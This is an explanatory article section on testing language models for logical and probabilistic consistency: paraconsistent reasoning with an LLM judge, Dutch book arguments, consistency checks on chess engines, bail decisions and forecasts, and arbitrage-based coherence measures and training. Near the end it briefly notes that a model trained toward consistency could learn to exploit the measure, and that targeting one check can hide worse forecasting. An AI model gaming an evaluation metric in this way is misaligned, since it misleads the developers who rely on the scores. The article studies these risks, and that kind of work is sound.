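In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes everything provable. Suppose a tax database contains both "Alice and Bob file jointly" and "Alice and Bob don't file jointly". The first statement implies that they file jointly or owe no tax. The second says they don't file jointly, so they owe no tax. The same argument proves that they owe a million dollars. A checker that misses one contradiction in its rules could therefore approve any answer. This is why Amazon's system tests whether the premises can all be true before it tests whether a claim follows from them.

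Paraconsistent logics block this argument, so that a contradiction about one thing doesn't affect conclusions about another. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) combines such a logic with a language model judge. A program handles the logic and queries the judge about basic statements, such as whether a drug is addictive. For each statement, it queries the judge on whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it.

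| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Contradictory | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Unknown |

On two sets of factual questions, three large models from 2024 and 2025 averaged F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.74 with this method, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when asked to answer true or false directly. But this method gave a definite verdict on only about 59% of the items, and its scores leave out the rest. The true-or-false scores cover every item, so the comparison is biased towards this method.

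The judges both verified and refuted the same statement about 30% of the time. The rate was 59% for GPT models and 20% for Claude models. These contradictory answers show that the judge is unreliable on a question, which a single true-or-false verdict would not show.

Allen and colleagues also tried the method on a database of 228 statements about medication safety. The program inferred 712 more statements and found 92 contradictions. For example, the rules implied that opioids aren't addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, and the judge refuted both. The program could still draw conclusions about other drugs, whereas in ordinary logic any one of these contradictions would have made every statement provable.

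These examples are real errors in the database, but some of the other contradictions may be the judge's mistakes, given how often the judges contradicted themselves on the factual questions. Allen and colleagues prove that the program's reasoning remains sound when a language model supplies the basic verdicts, but as with Z3, this doesn't guarantee that the inputs are correct. The program stores the judge's first verdict on each statement and reuses it, which keeps the reasoning stable but makes any mistake in that verdict permanent.

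## Forecasts checked against the laws of probability

A solver handles claims that are either true or false, but people also ask language models for forecasts, such as the probability that a party will win the next election. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

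A developer would have to wait years to score a model's forecasts for 2030, but can check today whether its forecasts on related questions conflict. If the model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever happens.

Forecasts are coherent if they all fit a single assignment of probabilities to the possible situations. Logical consistency is a special case, because forecasts of 100% for several claims are coherent exactly when the claims could all be true together.

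### The betting argument

Suppose someone treats their probabilities as fair prices. If they give an event 60%, they will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it happens, and they will also sell such a ticket for $0.60. If they also give 60% to the event not happening, they will pay $1.20 for both tickets. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they get $1 back and lose $0.20 whatever happens. If they give 40% to each side, a bettor can buy both tickets from them for $0.80 and collect $1.

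Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Bruno de Finetti later proved that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a related result that doesn't involve bets, which avoids the objection that a language model has no money to lose and never agreed to bet. For the Brier score and many similar measures, every incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set that gets a better total score in every possible outcome. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, the squared errors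 add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the event happens. With 50% and 50%, they add up to 0.50.

The guarantee covers only the total. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 60% to 50% raises the squared error on that question from 0.16 to 0.25.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models for consistency when nobody can check their answers directly. The method needs a rule for how the correct answers to related questions must relate to each other. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

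Chess engines were a natural test because they play better than any human. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, playing the engine's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to 0%. A few large inconsistencies are therefore compatible with strong play overall.

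To test bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the criminal record was made worse.

The forecasting test covered four rules. The table shows the share of cases with a "strong" violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

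| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions. The rows aren't comparable, however, because a strong violation of the negation rule requires a gap of 20 percentage points, while 4 points are enough for Bayes' rule, where the researchers took the square root of the gap (0.2² = 0.04). GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule may partly reflect this stricter standard.

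### Generating questions and measuring arbitrage

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these separate scales with a single measure and tested whether it predicts accuracy. They built the test as follows:

1. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All had known answers.
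2. For checks that combine questions, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 best combinations. This avoided questions like what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows.
3. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, such as whether two events will both happen.
4. Another call to a model rejected questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship.
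5. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. At fixed prices, a trader could repeat a winning bet forever, so they use a simulated market in which trades move the price. Moving the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns the trader ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't.

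With forecasts of 60% and 60%, the trader's best strategy is to move both prices to 50%. If the event happens, the trader earns

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

and earns the same if it doesn't. In general, if *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure is 0 when *p* + *q* = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but these forecasts give about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

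### Consistency and later accuracy

The next table lists the ten checks, how strongly forecasters' violations of each correlated with their Brier scores, and whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Does 50% pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
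|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast for both wordings | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
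| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It fails the "but" check because that check covers three mutually exclusive outcomes: A happens, B happens without A, or neither happens. At 50% each, their probabilities add up to 150%.

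The three checks that this forecaster fails had the highest correlations on the news questions, and the two conditional checks also had the highest correlations on questions from forecasting sites. One reason may be that hedging toward 50% doesn't help on these checks, so doing well on them takes more knowledge of how events are related.

Each column includes only 12 to 14 forecasters, and several are the same model with and without written reasoning. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Better models also tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten checks together.

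### Fifteen newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models on stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, each model received 60 days of returns and forecast 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. A program then found the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from all 14 forecasts together, with total stakes capped at $1.

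In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the next range up, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The first two add up to 78.33%, so the third is 3.34 points too high. Spreading bets over the three forecasts guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

This measure also equals the largest change to any one forecast when the forecasts are made coherent in the way that keeps that change as small as possible. For forecasts of 60% and 60%, it is 0.10, because both can move to 50%. At least one of them must therefore be off by 10 points or more. Similarly, half the rate of disagreement between repeated answers is a lower bound on the error rate.

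Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock prices in training, which could have improved their Brier scores. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so coherence on this task isn't simply a measure of general ability.

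GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts for 95% of questions, so comparing repeated answers would have missed most of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made it less coherent. Its incoherence rose most, to about ten times the original level, after remarks such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was 70%.

When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence nearly disappeared. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and other topics. For almost every combination of model and rule, most sets of related forecasts made in separate chats were open to a Dutch book. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

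These models can apply the laws of probability when related questions are presented together. But if a model's earlier answer of 60% is in its context, it only has to subtract to get 40% for the negation, so consistent answers are weak evidence that either forecast is good. Asking the questions in separate sessions is a harder test and better resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions.

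### Adjusting forecasts to be consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making forecasts consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their system generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts, and replaces the original forecast with the price the trader would set. Repeating the process up to four times gave these results on the news questions, where lower is better in every column:

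| Check used for adjustment | Violations of that check, before and after | Violations of the conditional check | Average violations, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting forecasts to satisfy the negation check nearly eliminated violations of that check, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. For example, if a model gives an event a 20% chance and its negation 40%, the second forecast implies a 60% chance of the event, and the adjusted forecast is about 38%. This is less accurate than the original forecast if 20% was about right.

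Forecasts on negated questions may well be less reliable. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on ordinary questions and 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both.

The other two adjustments improved accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't do so reliably. Part of the improvement probably comes from averaging. Adjusting for paraphrases amounts to averaging the forecasts for different wordings on a logarithmic scale, and averaging helps even without a consistency rule. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts of the same question, the Brier score fell by 6.6%.

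They also explain why consistency alone doesn't determine the right correction. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. The smallest correction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong.

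Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind each one, and produce new forecasts. The training penalized inaccuracy, inconsistency and large changes from the original forecasts. They compared it with other methods on 1,587 questions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that should be 100% |
|---|---|---|
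| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Smallest change that makes them consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, without the forecasters' reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |

Both methods that achieved perfect consistency were less accurate than the trained model, and one was less accurate than the uncorrected forecasts. This doesn't contradict Predd and colleagues' theorem, which applies to the total score for the whole group, whereas the Brier scores here cover only the original questions.

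In the last two rows, removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but hardly affected consistency. Removing the consistency penalty left many more violations but didn't make the forecasts significantly less accurate. In this experiment, the gain in accuracy came mainly from comparing the evidence behind the forecasts, and the penalty mainly made the forecasts more consistent. Consistency may still be valuable to someone who has to base a decision on several forecasts at once.

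### Consistency as a training target

A forecaster can pass every possible consistency check and still be wrong throughout. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns a probability of 100% to everything that follows from that prediction and 0% to everything that conflicts with it. No bettor could guarantee a profit against these forecasts whatever happened, but almost anyone who bet against them would make money.

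Few developers would train a model like that deliberately, but targeting one check can make that check weaker evidence of quality. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the negation rule, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. A developer who checked only negation would have thought the model had become a much better forecaster.

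Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to exploit the measure. They suggest having an adversary generate the checks the model is likely to do worst on. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on a general theorem about rational forecasts instead of a list of checks. A penalty that covered all the laws of probability would catch the forecaster who always answers 50%, but training would also have to reward accuracy, because the penalty would never catch the forecaster who is certain about the stocks.

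Some evidence suggests that coherence and accuracy can improve together. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training with an arbitrage penalty removed incoherence and made a model more accurate on factual questions than a control model. The training also included a Brier score term, which accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement on negations.

Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions, then ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but results on the negation check got worse. The training didn't target these checks, so the overall improvement is stronger evidence of better forecasting than it would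 be if the model had been trained to pass them.
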